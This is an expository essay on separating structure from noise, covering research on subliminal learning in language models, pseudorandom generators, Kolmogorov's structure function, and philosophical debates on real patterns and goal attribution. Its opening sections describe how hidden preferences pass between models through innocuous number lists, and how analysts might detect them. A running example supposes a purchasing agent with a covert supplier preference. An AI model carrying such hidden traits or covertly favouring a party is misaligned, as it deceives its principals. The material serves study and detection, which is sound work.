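The result depends heavily on the training method. The 87% came from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which lets the weights change in only a few directions, here only one for each block of weights. When the researchers let all the weights change freely, the student named the cat only 3% of the time. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was a by-product of LoRA. But Feng and colleagues found that training all the weights also passed on the preference strongly when the student had 500,000 lists to learn from, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

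The most important control trains a student from a different starting model. Feng and colleagues had a Qwen model that favored cats write a million lists, then trained both a Qwen student and a Llama student on them. The Qwen student named the cat in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named it in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training.

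Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied the starting model more systematically, using the small Pythia models. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. When teacher and student shared a starting model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control, and the median gain among these was 35 percentage points. When the two models had started from different random weights and read their training data in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. The effect can therefore occur without a shared starting model, contrary to what earlier work had suggested, but it is then usually tiny.

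Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that an instruction such as "You love cats" has nearly the same effect as adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. The vector changes what the model says about animals and slightly changes which numbers the model writes. A student trained on those numbers learns a similar vector and so acquires a preference for cats.

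Another test measured how well each model could predict number lists with and without its own vector for the trait. Prediction error of this kind is a description length, because a better prediction means a shorter code. A model's own vector shortened the description of lists that model had written, but OLMo's vectors lengthened the description when OLMo predicted Qwen's lists. In terms of K(x|y), the vector for "loves cats" is useful background knowledge only together with the right weights.

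A rival account, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), treats the teacher as a random network when it generates numbers. The link between cats and particular numbers would then arise by chance from the starting weights, so only a model with nearly the same weights would share it. That would explain why shuffling the numbers destroyed the effect in earlier experiments. But Tang and colleagues found weak transfer even between unrelated models, which fits this account poorly.

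Even without the weights, an observer can sometimes find a pattern in numbers that look random. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher wrote each number, then built artificial lists by drawing every number independently at those rates. In the Pythia models, these lists passed on 40–92% of the preference. Anyone could detect a difference in frequencies by comparing the lists with numbers from an unbiased teacher. In the OLMo models, the artificial lists passed on only 5–36%, so most of the signal there must lie in how the numbers depend on each other or on the request.

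Finding out what the pattern means is a separate problem, and the weights are very useful for solving it. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), Hu, Koyejo and Potts searched for the instruction that would make the teacher's lists most probable, and some of their methods recovered the hidden instruction from the numbers. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues worked without the numbers. They examined how training had changed the student's weights and ranked 12,688 English words by how well each fitted the change. The teacher's favourite animal or colour ranked first for 24 of 30 students.

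Subliminal learning is also fragile. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer from an instructed teacher in only one of four models tested. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the standard opening instruction from its training, but in only 13% without it. Students may also pick up a topic more than an attitude. When Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from a teacher that hated cats, the students named the cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model.

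An analyst who has the purchasing agent's weights could use the same idea to test for a hidden instruction, by calculating the probability of the logged choices with and without the suspected instruction "Prefer Harlow". Suppose the instruction makes the log 2¹⁵⁰ times as probable, which shortens the log's description by 150 bits. Writing out the instruction takes 112 bits (13 characters and an end mark, at 8 bits each), which leaves a net saving of 38 bits. That would be strong evidence against noise, and an analyst without the weights couldn't get it this way.

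### Pseudorandom generators and residual C

Even an analyst who knows how residual C arose may be unable to find its pattern. If the analyst has the complete log and the generator's code but not the seed, trying every possible seed would reveal the right one, given enough computing power.

Cryptographers define a secure pseudorandom generator by what a limited observer can't do. Let G be a program that expands a seed s of k bits into n bits, with n larger than k, and let u be n bits from a fair coin. Let D be any efficient program that reads n bits and answers 1 or 0, where 1 might mean "this came from the generator". G is a pseudorandom generator in the strict sense if, for every such D,

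| Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1] |

is negligible. This means that, as k grows, the difference eventually falls below 1/kᶜ for every fixed c. In other words, D gives the answer 1 about equally often for both sources. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that this is equivalent to being unable to predict the next bit: no efficient program that has read the output so far can do noticeably better than a guess.

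If C used such a generator, the guarantee would extend to the agent's misses. Suppose that someone had a fast test which could tell C's residuals from 100 misses placed by chance. We could turn this into a fast test of the generator itself:

1. Take a string of bits that may come from the generator or from a fair coin.
2. Use the bits to shuffle the numbers from 1 to 1,000, and place misses at the first 100.
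3. Apply the test to the resulting residual.

This procedure would distinguish the generator from a coin, which contradicts the definition. So with a secure generator, C would pass fast tests as reliably as coin flips would, including tests nobody has invented yet. All this assumes one-way functions exist.

The definition also doesn't cover a seed of fixed length, because it concerns what happens as k grows. C's seed has only 32 bits, so a computer can try every possibility. With a 256-bit seed, a computer that tried a billion billion seeds per second for a century would have a chance of about 3 in 10⁵⁰ of finding the right one.

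### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Even with a time limit, Kolmogorov complexity doesn't reflect what an analyst without the seed can work out, because it counts a short program that the analyst has no practical way to find. Finzi and colleagues proposed a pair of measures under which a secure generator's output counts as random. These measures apply to a source of data, not to a single string, so the observer has to choose a model before knowing which seed the source will use.

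A model here is a program P that assigns a probability P(x) to every string x. Within a time limit of T steps, it has to be able both to calculate this probability and to produce samples. For a source X, let P* be the model that minimises

length of P + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where E stands for the average over the source's outputs. This is the length of a two-part description, in which the program states the rule and the second term counts the bits still needed to specify the data. Finzi and colleagues give the two parts names:

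- **Epiplexity**, written S_T(X), is the length of P*. It measures how much structure an observer with time T can use.
- **Time-bounded entropy**, written H_T(X), is the average of log₂ 1/P*(X). It measures what remains unpredictable to that observer.

In the best model for the mechanism behind Residual A, misses are independent and have probability 10%. Residual A has low epiplexity because the model's program is short, and its time-bounded entropy is 469 bits for 1,000 choices. Residual B also has low epiplexity, but its entropy is zero because the rule fully determines it.

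Finzi and colleagues proved that the output of a secure generator is almost equivalent to real coin tosses for an observer limited to polynomial time. If no efficient test can distinguish n bits of output from coin tosses with an advantage of more than ε, the output's time-bounded entropy is above n − 2 − nε, and its epiplexity is at most a constant plus nε. When a secure generator expands a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the output therefore has only 256 bits of ordinary entropy but nearly a million bits of time-bounded entropy.

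Any fast model that compressed the generator's output could also be used to distinguish that output from coin tosses. Suppose the model often gave the generator's strings codes 20 bits shorter than the strings themselves. Fewer than one in a million coin-toss strings can have codes that short, so checking the code length would tell the two sources apart.

### Reading structure from a training curve

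Nobody can search through all possible models, so Finzi and colleagues estimate both quantities by training a neural network. Before the network learns from each piece of data, they record how many bits it would need to encode that piece. This number, the loss, falls as the network finds patterns. The final loss gives the time-bounded entropy, and the area between the loss curve and this final level gives the epiplexity.

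Suppose a network is trained on a long log of the purchasing agent's choices. At first it assigns equal probability to hits and misses, so its loss is 1 bit per choice. Over the first 200 choices the loss falls steadily to 0.469 bits and stays there. The area between the loss curve and this final level is ½ × 0.531 × 200 ≈ 53 bits, which is the estimated epiplexity. The network has learned only the miss rate. If the loss later fell again, the network would have found another pattern.

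This method is easy to apply but not rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another. Finzi and colleagues also use a stricter method, in which they train a student network on data that another network generates and add up the bits needed to correct the student's predictions at each step. It takes two to ten times as long and usually gives a figure several times smaller, although the two methods mostly agree on which data have more structure. Both depend on how well the researchers train the networks, so a flat curve shows only that these networks found nothing.

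One of their experiments used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a fixed rule sets each cell based on its own state and the states of its two neighbours. The researchers trained networks to predict the row after 48 steps from a random starting row of 64 cells, using 100 million tokens (units of data) for each rule.

| Rule | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | What happened in training |
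|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Low | Low | The loss quickly reached its final level |
| 30 | High | Low | The loss made no progress |
| 54 | Medium | High | The loss kept falling slowly |

The starting row y and the rule completely determine the final row x, and each rule takes only a few lines of code, so K(x|y) is tiny in all three cases. The networks had a complete record and all the information they needed, but they couldn't distinguish the results of rule 30 from noise because they couldn't do the calculation.

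More computing power doesn't always reveal more structure. Under rule 54, small patterns travel along the row and collide, and a network with limited computing power has to learn many facts about them. The researchers also trained a network that worked out the intermediate rows one by one. Above a certain amount of computing power, its total description length and epiplexity both dropped abruptly, probably because it had learned to apply the simple rule.

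The order of the data also matters when computing power is limited. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games with the final board placed either before or after the moves. Both versions have nearly the same Kolmogorov complexity, but working out the moves from the board is hard, while the reverse is straightforward. With enough training, the researchers measured more unpredictability and more structure in the version that began with the board, but they found no difference at small computing budgets.

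In another experiment, the researchers ran rule 30 for four steps on rows of 32 cells and hid part of the record, the first few cells of the starting row. The networks could still work out the hidden cells, because the later cells of the final row ruled out most of the possibilities. But the computing power they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if they had to try every combination.

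## Whether data divide in only one way into structure and noise

Kolmogorov's 1974 proposal is the best mathematical case for a single division of data into structure and noise, but the division often isn't the one an analyst wants. The proposal makes precise the idea that an observer with complete records and unlimited computing power could divide any data by looking for its shortest two-part description. On this view, the rule in that description would be the true structure of the data, and everything else would be noise in an absolute sense.

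### Kolmogorov's structure function

In Kolmogorov's scheme, a rule is a finite set S of strings, such as all strings of 1,000 digits that contain exactly 100 ones. If the data x belong to S, a description of x can start with a program that lists S, which takes K(S) bits, and then give the position of x in the list. The position takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of strings in S. The structure function shows how few bits the position can take when the rule may use at most α bits:

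h_x(α) = min { log₂|S| : S contains x and K(S) ≤ α }.

The two parts together describe x completely, so their total length can't be less than K(x), apart from a small constant. A rule is a sufficient statistic if the total equals K(x) up to that constant, and the shortest such rule is the minimal sufficient statistic. The part it leaves over is incompressible, because any pattern in it would allow a description of x shorter than K(x).

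Take the purchasing agent with a weak preference for the supplier Harlow. Harlow is the more expensive seller in 200 of the 1,000 choices, and all 100 misses fall among these 200, with no further pattern. Suppose programs can read the list of offers, including sellers' names. The rule lengths in this table are invented, but the numbers of leftover bits come from counting the possible arrangements of the misses.

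| Rule | Bits for the rule | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any string of 1,000 digits | 20 | 1,000 | 1,020 |
| Exactly 100 misses | 40 | 464 | 504 |
| Exactly 100 misses, all where Harlow charges more | 100 | 196 | 296 |
| The same, plus the outcomes of the first 50 of those 200 choices | 150 | 146 | 296 |
| This residual only | 296 | 0 | 296 |

The Harlow rule in the third row is the minimal sufficient statistic. The two rules above it underfit because they leave out the preference, and the two below it overfit because they only move bits from the list of misses into the rule. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, would call the 100 bits of the Harlow rule the meaningful information in the residual and the other 196 bits noise.

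For Residual A, whose misses come from radioactive decay, the second row is already the best: a 40-bit rule leaves 464 bits of noise. For Residual B, with a miss on every tenth choice, the rule is a set that contains only B, so there is no noise at all. For residual C, if the log is long enough to reveal the pseudorandom generator, the rule is the set of all 2³² residuals the generator can produce. The noise is then the 32-bit seed, however long the log gets. (Epiplexity is a similar measure of rule length for observers with limited computing time.)

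### The case for a single division

In *Algorithmic Information Theory*, Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) present the structure function as a formal way to distinguish structural information from random information. Two theorems support this reading.

The first result connects short descriptions with good fit. A rule that describes a set S containing x fits x well if x has a low randomness deficiency in S, meaning that log₂|S| − K(x|S) is small and x looks like a typical member of S. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that, among rules of length at most α, the one that gives the shortest two-part description of x also has the lowest deficiency, up to a margin of error. This holds for every α and every string x, not just with high probability.

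*Algorithmic statistics* (Vereshchagin and Shen, 2016) illustrates a practical use of the theorem with several scientists who offer competing explanations of the same data. None of them can prove that the data contain no further pattern, but each can show how long their two-part description is, so anyone can see which is shortest.

The other theorem concerns uniqueness. If the total length drops sharply once the rule reaches a certain length, as it does at the Harlow rule, then all the best rules of that length contain nearly the same information, and a short program can turn any one into any other. Vereshchagin and Shen explain why, despite this theorem, restoring an old recording with dust and scratches is not a mathematical problem with one answer. It would be one if the original sound were the minimal sufficient statistic.

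### Arbitrary details count as noise

The minimal sufficient statistic leaves out arbitrary details, even ones that matter. Suppose the agent favours one of two sellers for each of 300 items, with no pattern in which it favours. A table of these favourites takes 300 bits. The total description length is the same whether the table goes in the rule or in the leftover, and the minimal sufficient statistic is the shorter rule, so the table goes in the leftover. The rule then includes only the fact that the agent has a favourite seller for each item, and which seller it favours counts as noise. But a company needs the table to forecast the agent's next purchase.

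Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, make the same point with the genome of the worm *C. elegans*. About a tenth of it consists of regions where short runs of the DNA bases A and T recur roughly every ten bases. The interval is probably ten rather than twenty partly by accident, so part of this pattern is noise by Kolmogorov's standard. But biologists study the whole pattern, including its accidental features, because it seems to affect whether certain genes are active. Suñé and Martínez also object that a sufficient statistic has to capture every regularity at once, whereas scientists usually study one partial regularity at a time.

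### Rules about which programs halt

No algorithm can compute the minimal sufficient statistic in general, just as none can compute K. Vereshchagin and Shen (2015), in *Algorithmic statistics revisited*, report the stronger result that, even given K(x), no algorithm can always estimate to within a tenth of the string's length the rule length at which the fit changes from poor to good.

A stranger difficulty is that an optimal rule may contain no information specific to the data. Vereshchagin and Shen describe how to build such rules:

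1. Choose a number m no smaller than K(x). Run all programs of up to m bits in parallel, and list each string the first time a program prints it.
2. Write the number of strings on the finished list as a sum of powers of two, and cut the list into groups of those sizes. A list of 13 strings, for example, would give groups of 8, 4 and 1.
3. Use the group that contains x as the rule for x.

Identifying a group of 2ˢ strings takes about m − s bits, and finding x within it takes s more. For any rule, some group built this way does at least as well, up to the margin of error. But the information in the group depends only on m − s. It amounts to the number of strings that have programs of at most m − s bits, and from that number we could work out which programs of about that length eventually halt. The number has nothing to do with x, so two unrelated recordings could have the same "structure",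 which Vereshchagin and Shen say "looks like a failure."

The problem extends beyond these artificial groups because the best rules at a sharp drop are interchangeable. Any rule at such a drop must carry the same information about halting programs if its length is well above the margin of error. The margin is some multiple of log₂ n for a string of n digits. For the agent's log, log₂ n is about 10 bits, but the theorems don't give the multiple, so a rule as short as the Harlow one may not have this problem.

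### Strings with no simple rule

Some strings have short descriptions but no simple rule that leaves a random remainder. We can prove this for strings of 1,000 digits, to within a few dozen bits.

1. Consider all rules of up to 300 bits that contain at most 2⁶⁰⁰ strings each. There are fewer than 2³⁰¹ such rules, so together they contain fewer than 2⁹⁰¹ strings. Most strings of 1,000 digits therefore belong to none of them.
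2. Let u be the first string, in numerical order, that belongs to none of them.
3. To find u, it is enough to know which program of up to 300 bits runs longest before it halts. We run all the others for the same time, collect the rules they print, and look for the first string left out. So K(u) is only about 300 bits.
4. Any rule of up to 300 bits that does contain u must have more than 2⁶⁰⁰ members. Pointing to a typical member takes over 600 bits, but u needs only about 300, so its deficiency is at least about 300 bits.

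A 300-bit rule for u therefore always leaves a remainder with a lot of pattern in it. In the extreme case, the only worthwhile rules are those that allow all strings of this length, part of that set, or only the string itself. Vitányi's *Meaningful Information* describes related objects in which all the information is meaningful and no randomness remains.

An analyst is unlikely to meet such a string. Vereshchagin and Shen show that strings without a simple good rule contain a lot of information about which programs halt, and that a simple random process is very unlikely to produce such information. The bound on this probability halves with each extra bit that the best rule needs. But the bound also weakens as the process's own program gets longer, so it guarantees little about an agent with billions of weights unless the weights came from a process with a short description.

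### Narrowing the choice of rules

One possible repair is to accept only "strong" rules. A rule is strong if a short program that halts on every input can compute it from the data. This requirement excludes some of the rules about halting programs. But for some strings, the only strong rules are very simple ones and the one that spells out the whole string.

One can also fix a class of rules in advance. For a message sent through a noisy channel that flips some digits, a natural class is the Hamming balls. A Hamming ball contains every string that differs from a central string in at most r places. A goal attribution with a list of misses has this form, and its centre is the sequence of choices the goal predicts. For the purchasing agent, r is 100, and picking out the actual choices within the ball takes about 465 bits. Vereshchagin and Shen report that short descriptions and good fit still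 go together for Hamming balls.

This makes the division more useful, but the analyst needs a reason to choose one class over another. The data alone can't provide that reason, although knowledge of the channel or the agent might.

The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd faced a similar difficulty with effective complexity, a measure they proposed in the 1990s. An object's effective complexity is the length of a concise description of its regularities, leaving out its random features. Someone has to decide which features count as regularities, and Gell-Mann and Lloyd accepted that this decision depends partly on what the observer considers important. The philosopher James McAllister objected in 2003 that this dependence on the observer makes effective complexity unsuitable as a measure of the information in an object.

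### McAllister's argument that every pattern is real

McAllister denies that any one division of data into structure and noise is privileged. In *Algorithmic randomness in empirical data*, McAllister (2003) claimed that sets of observations can't be compressed at all, because patternless disturbances affect the individual data points. On this view, a scientific law describes a pattern that the data contain along with some noise, rather than compressing the data.

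This claim is too strong. In Residual A, radioactive decay causes every miss and the list of misses is incompressible, but the whole log still shrinks from 1,000 bits to 504. Critics replied with evidence that real data do compress, and Suñé and Martínez point out that ordinary software compresses photographs and sound recordings without losing any information. In the 2026 chapter *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister accepts that a formula plus a list of discrepancies is typically shorter than a full transcript if the pattern accounts for much of the variation.

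The chapter makes a different argument, which doesn't need the earlier claim:

1. Any data set is the sum of any string of the same length and a suitable remainder.
2. The world causes the whole data set, so something in the world causes each component.
3. A pattern is evidence of whatever causes it.
4. No objective test separates patterns that correspond to something in the world from patterns that don't.

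McAllister concludes that all patterns are equally real, and that noise in one context must be signal in another.

Step 1 is true, but it is only arithmetic. We could toss a coin 1,000 times, call the results a pattern, and record where they differ from the agent's choices, which would be about half the time. Stating the pattern would take 1,000 bits and the differences another 1,000, so this description would be twice as long as the raw log.

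Step 2 doesn't follow from the fact that the world causes the data. Suppose someone tosses the coins in another country a year after the last purchase. If the coins had landed differently, the agent would still have made the same choices, and only the remainder would have changed. McAllister argues that the data set would be undetermined without a cause for each component, but the causes only have to determine the whole. Anyone can split the data up afterwards, just as we can write 12 as 5 + 7 without supposing that the 5 and the 7 had separate causes.

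Step 3 is reasonable for patterns that have causes, so the rest of the dispute is about step 4. McAllister says an objective test can't assume what the world contains and can't depend on investigators' choices, such as a rule that only patterns with less than 10% noise are real. He argues that neither prediction nor compression provides such a test.

### Prediction and compression as tests

A pattern passes the test of prediction if it fits new data as well as it fitted the old. McAllister replies that every pattern is present in the new data at some level of noise, so a failed prediction only changes our estimate of that level. He sees no level that could separate real patterns from the rest, but chance provides one that isn't arbitrary. When two options are equally common, a pattern that matches only half of the new choices does no better than chance. Further coin tosses would still match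 about half of the choices, while "takes the cheaper offer" should continue to match about 90%.

McAllister also imagines a final data set containing every observation ever made, which leaves nothing to predict. The order in which scientists made and checked their predictions would then be irrelevant. But the compression test doesn't depend on that order, because it allows for any amount of searching after the data are in.

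McAllister offers a thought experiment against the compression test. Suppose that a real structure produces a pattern P, which gives the shortest description of some data, and that another pattern, Q, has no cause. We could keep the real structure but replace the other causes so that Q gives the shortest description of the new data. The compression test would then favour Q, although the real structure still produces P.

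Something like this could happen to the purchasing agent if the company installed software that replaced a random 60% of its choices with whichever offer came first on the page. Suppose the order of the offers is unrelated to price. The agent would still compare prices exactly as before, but the log would match "takes the cheaper offer" only 66% of the time and "takes the first offer" 80% of the time. Before we count the lengths of the rules, the price rule would save 75 bits per 1,000 choices and the position rule would save 278.

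McAllister is right that the best pattern depends on the surroundings, and this is a serious objection to the view that only the best pattern is real. Under Dennett's weaker criterion, a pattern is real if it allows some description shorter than the full transcript. Both patterns meet this criterion once the log is long enough that each saves more bits than it takes to state, and a rule that uses both saves about 407 bits per 1,000 choices.

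Q now has a cause in the new data. If Q had nothing to do with how the data arose, it would be very unlikely to save many bits in describing them. Anyone who arranges the new causes to match Q gives Q a cause, as the company did when it installed the software.

The thought experiment does show that a real cause can leave almost no trace in the data. If the software overrode 99% of choices, using the price pattern would save less than a tenth of a bit over the whole log. So a failure to compress doesn't show that a cause is absent.

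Compression has another justification, which comes from Bayesian statistics. Suppose that we give a rule of L bits a prior probability of 2⁻ᴸ. The length of the two-part description is then L plus the number of bits the data need under the rule, or

−log₂(prior probability × probability of the data under the rule).

The rule with the shortest description is therefore the most probable, and a rule whose description is 10 bits shorter than its rival's is about 1,000 times as probable. The critics of McAllister's 2003 article relied on this connection. The connection depends on the prior, and so on the description language, which makes McAllister's complaint about investigators' choices partly right. The choice among ordinary languages usually won't matter for patterns that save thousands of bits, but it may matter for one that saves 75.

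One project's noise is often another's signal. Astronomers studying starlight with ground-based telescopes treated the marks left by atmospheric ozone as noise. R. Elizabeth Griffin later used these marks to study how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century. Even the misses in Residual A could interest a physicist who wants to know when the atoms decayed, but their relevance to the physicist wouldn't give them a shorter description or make the next one predictable.

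### Stricter criteria for real patterns

Other philosophers have tried to exclude patterns that add nothing to a description. James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed that a pattern is real only if it supports predictions and no physically possible computer could make the same predictions using a more economical pattern. McAllister objects that "physically possible" assumes current physics, and that the criterion allows at most one real pattern in each data set.

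Suñé and Martínez argue that the criterion allows too many patterns. They restate it in terms of Kolmogorov complexity and test it on an artificial data set made of three random blocks of 200 megabytes each, followed by an exact copy of all three. The complexity of the data set is therefore about 600 megabytes. The first block is a real pattern, since it occurs twice. Suppose we add 200 megabytes of unrelated random digits to that block. The padded block still helps to describe the data, and only a simpler pattern that reproduces the entire data set could rule it out. No such pattern exists, because reproducing the data takes about 600 megabytes and the padded block has only 400. The criterion therefore counts the padded block as real, even though half of it is useless. On this reading, McAllister's second objection is mistaken, because several partial patterns can meet the criterion at once.

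Suñé and Martínez propose a simpler criterion. A pattern Q is dispensable for the data D if there is a simpler pattern P such that

K(D|P, Q) = K(D|P).

In other words, Q is no help to someone who already has P. A pattern is real if it carries information about at least one data set and is not dispensable for it. This excludes the padded block, because the original block carries the same information about the data. Likewise, "prefers Harlow" makes "prefers Harlow, a firm founded in 1987" dispensable. But anyone can make a random string count as a real pattern by writing it down twice and calling the result a data set. Suñé and Martínez therefore require data from actual research, but leave open exactly what qualifies.

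Another proposal measures how hard it is to interpret a system as having a pattern. The pattern is present if a short program can translate the system's states into the model's states. A program that reads the agent's log as an attempt to save money only has to compare two prices, while one that reads it as a record of unrelated coin tosses would have to be about as long as the record. This test excludes the artificial patterns in McAllister's argument, although someone still has to decide how short the program must be.

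These criteria rule out coin tosses and padding, but they can still leave several patterns in the same data. Dennett accepted this. He thought patterns with different amounts of noise could all support good predictions, and that two interpreters could disagree about the same person without either being wrong.

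## Rival goal attributions that disagree about which acts are noise

Two people can attribute different goals to the same agent, predict it equally well, and disagree about which of its acts are mistakes. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett argues that in some cases no further fact could show which of them is right. If so, the same acts may be noise under one goal attribution but not under another that is just as good.

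### Two bettors

Dennett begins with two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones has found a simple pattern with many exceptions, and chooses odds that allow for them. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so Brown's pattern is more complicated but has a lower exception rate, perhaps 5%. Brown tells Jones that the noise is really pattern, and Jones answers that this is a matter of taste. Brown has to work hard for each prediction, and Jones may earn as much by making more bets with a sloppier system.

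The purchasing agent example shows when this answer is right. Suppose Jones predicts the agent's choices from the goal "minimise cost" and is wrong 10% of the time, while Brown uses a more complicated attribution and is wrong 4% of the time. A bookmaker offers even odds on every choice. A bettor who is wrong with probability p, and who always stakes the share of capital that maximises long-run growth, gains an average of 1 − H(p) bits per bet, where H is the binary entropy and a gain of one bit doubles the capital. Jones gains 0.531 bits per bet and Brown gains 0.758, so Jones can keep up by making about ten bets in the time Brown makes seven.

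Dennett thinks scientists often give up accuracy to save work in the same way. Engineers use Newton's mechanics where Einstein's would be more accurate, and some models of markets assume perfectly rational buyers and sellers. But the bets don't yet show that the line between pattern and noise depends on the observer, because Jones can admit that Brown knows more about the series and still decline to do the extra work.

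### A clause about one supplier

The extra complexity can be measured in bits. Suppose a second analyst, whose log includes the suppliers' names, proposes "minimise cost, but favour Harlow when prices are close", where "close" means within 2%. Harlow is slightly more expensive than the other seller in 80 of the 1,000 choices, and the agent buys from Harlow in 70 of these. The choices are classified under the two attributions as follows.

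| Choices | Number | "Minimise cost" | "Minimise cost, but favour Harlow when prices are close" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harlow slightly more expensive, agent buys from Harlow | 70 | Miss | Hit |
| Harlow slightly more expensive, agent takes the cheaper offer | 10 | Hit | Miss |
| All others, agent takes the more expensive offer | 30 | Miss | Miss |
| All others, agent takes the cheaper offer | 890 | Hit | Hit |

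The cost attribution has 100 misses, which take 464 bits to list. The Harlow attribution has 40, which take 238 bits, so it gives the shorter description if its extra clause takes fewer than 226 bits. The Harlow attribution also adds some noise as it removes some, because ten purchases that counted as successes under the cost attribution now count as misses.

The result can depend on the description language. Suppose the clause takes 60 bits in a language with built-in commands for comparing suppliers and percentages, and 300 bits in a language that has to define them. The Harlow attribution wins by 166 bits in the first language, and the cost attribution wins by 74 bits in the second. Two analysts with the same log but different languages would then disagree about whether the agent's 70 purchases from Harlow are noise.

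A longer log resolves this disagreement. The clause adds the same number of bits however long the log is, and the invariance theorem limits how much that number can differ between languages. The clause also shortens the list of misses, by about 0.227 bits per choice. The Harlow attribution therefore gives the shorter total description after roughly 270 choices in one language and 1,330 in the other. With 10,000 choices and the same miss rates, its list of misses is about 2,266 bits shorter, far more than the clause adds in either language.

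### Ella

More data helped in the earlier case because one attribution had a lower miss rate. In Dennett's harder case, two interpretations are about equally successful. Jones and Brown each predict the behaviour of a woman called Ella from her beliefs and desires. They agree on the general picture but idealise it differently, so their predictions sometimes differ. If both are wrong, they both blame noise. When they disagree, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is, and there may be no pattern in who is right that either could use to improve their predictions.

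In Dennett's example of a serious disagreement, Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Brown seems to have understood her better. But Jones expected some errors and can count this as one of them, just as Brown did after wrongly predicting whether Ella would order steak or lobster.

Dennett agrees that a close look at Ella's last moments would have supported Brown. But he replies that anyone who used such details would have stopped interpreting her through beliefs and desires and started tracking the underlying mechanisms, which both interpreters had chosen to ignore for the sake of practical prediction. He also accepts that some interpretations are wrong, which shows when their defenders need ever stranger additions, such as that Ella mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates. Yet he thinks two interpretations could both stay compact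 and reliable in the long run while disagreeing about crucial cases, and that "nothing deeper would settle the issue".

The philosopher Donald Davidson took a milder view of rival interpretations, comparing them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperature with different numbers. Dennett objects that the comparison fails because Brown and Jones make different bets about what Ella will do, whereas switching temperature scales doesn't change a weather forecast.

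The purchasing agent can produce such a tie. Suppose a third analyst proposes "minimise cost, but favour fast delivery when prices are close". Harlow usually delivers fastest, so this attribution mostly agrees with the Harlow attribution. They disagree on 40 of the 1,000 choices, each correctly predicts 20 of those, and both miss another 20. Each attribution therefore has 40 misses, which take 238 bits to list. If the clauses are equally long and these rates continue, the two will still be tied after 10,000 choices.

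Chance alone can make one attribution look much better in such a tie. If the agent's disputed choices are like coin tosses, one attribution typically leads by about 30 bits after 1,000 choices and 90 bits after 10,000. A 90-bit lead would be overwhelming evidence if one of the two noise models were correct, but here both are wrong. Each assumes that misses are equally likely throughout the log, but half of the misses it counts fall in the few disputed choices.

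The company could hide the delivery times and see whether the agent still pays slightly more for Harlow, which might show which goal attribution is better. Dennett claims only that such tests need not always favor one attribution.

### The goal and its flaws

In a footnote, Dennett mentions two observers who agree exactly about what a machine will do, but interpret it as two different Turing machines. Both observers think the machine occasionally makes errors, but they disagree about which outputs are errors. Dennett says there is no answer to which Turing machine it really is. The observers would always place the same bets on what the machine will do, so betting could not favor one interpretation over the other.

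Two engineers could disagree about the purchasing agent in the same way. One says that it aims to minimise cost but to favour Harlow when prices are close. The other says that it aims only to minimise cost, and that a fault makes it choose Harlow when prices are close. Their descriptions predict the same choices, need the same list of 40 exceptions, and are about the same length. But one engineer counts the 70 purchases from Harlow as successes and the other counts them as malfunctions.

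Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the agent's biases and mistakes. A pair fits the agent if p(R) = π, where π is the agent's behaviour in every situation. Every reward function belongs to some pair that fits, because some planner produces π whatever reward function it is given.

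It seems natural to exclude such pairs by preferring short descriptions. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that three absurd pairs are nearly as short as any fitting pair can be:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces π anyway.
- The agent wants only to do whatever π prescribes, and its planner succeeds perfectly.
- The agent wants to avoid whatever π prescribes, and its planner always picks the worst action.

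These three are short because any pair that fits contains enough information to produce π, and a short program can turn π into each of them.

Reversing a goal also adds almost nothing to the length of the description. If the pair (p, R) fits, so does (−p, −R), where the goal is reversed and the planner reverses it back before acting. The agent that wants to save money and fails 100 times could therefore be an agent that wants to waste money and fails 900 times. Listing the 100 exceptional choices takes 464 bits on both readings, even though the second sounds absurd.

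Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the agent's policy π completely, so more data can't help the observer choose between rival goal attributions. They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", for example about what counts as approximately rational behaviour. People who judge each other's aims and mistakes must already share some of these assumptions.

The theorem holds for languages in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, and a language could be designed to favour any pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would call reasonable is longer than the absurd ones, though the result about opposite goals doesn't depend on this. They support the conjecture by arguing that human biases are very complicated. For instance, an irrelevant number seems to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay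 for wine. This support is weak, because a complicated pair might still be the shortest way to produce complicated behaviour.

The choice among these pairs doesn't affect prediction, but it matters to someone who wants to help the agent get what it wants. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes these two purposes. If a helper can't rule out any reward function, then whatever the helper does, the loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

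### Goals that call for random acts

The analyst who dismissed the agent's misses as noise assumed that behavior with no pattern serves no further goal. The game of matching pennies is a counterexample. Two players show heads or tails at the same time. One player, the matcher, wins a dollar if the coins agree, and the opponent wins a dollar if they differ.

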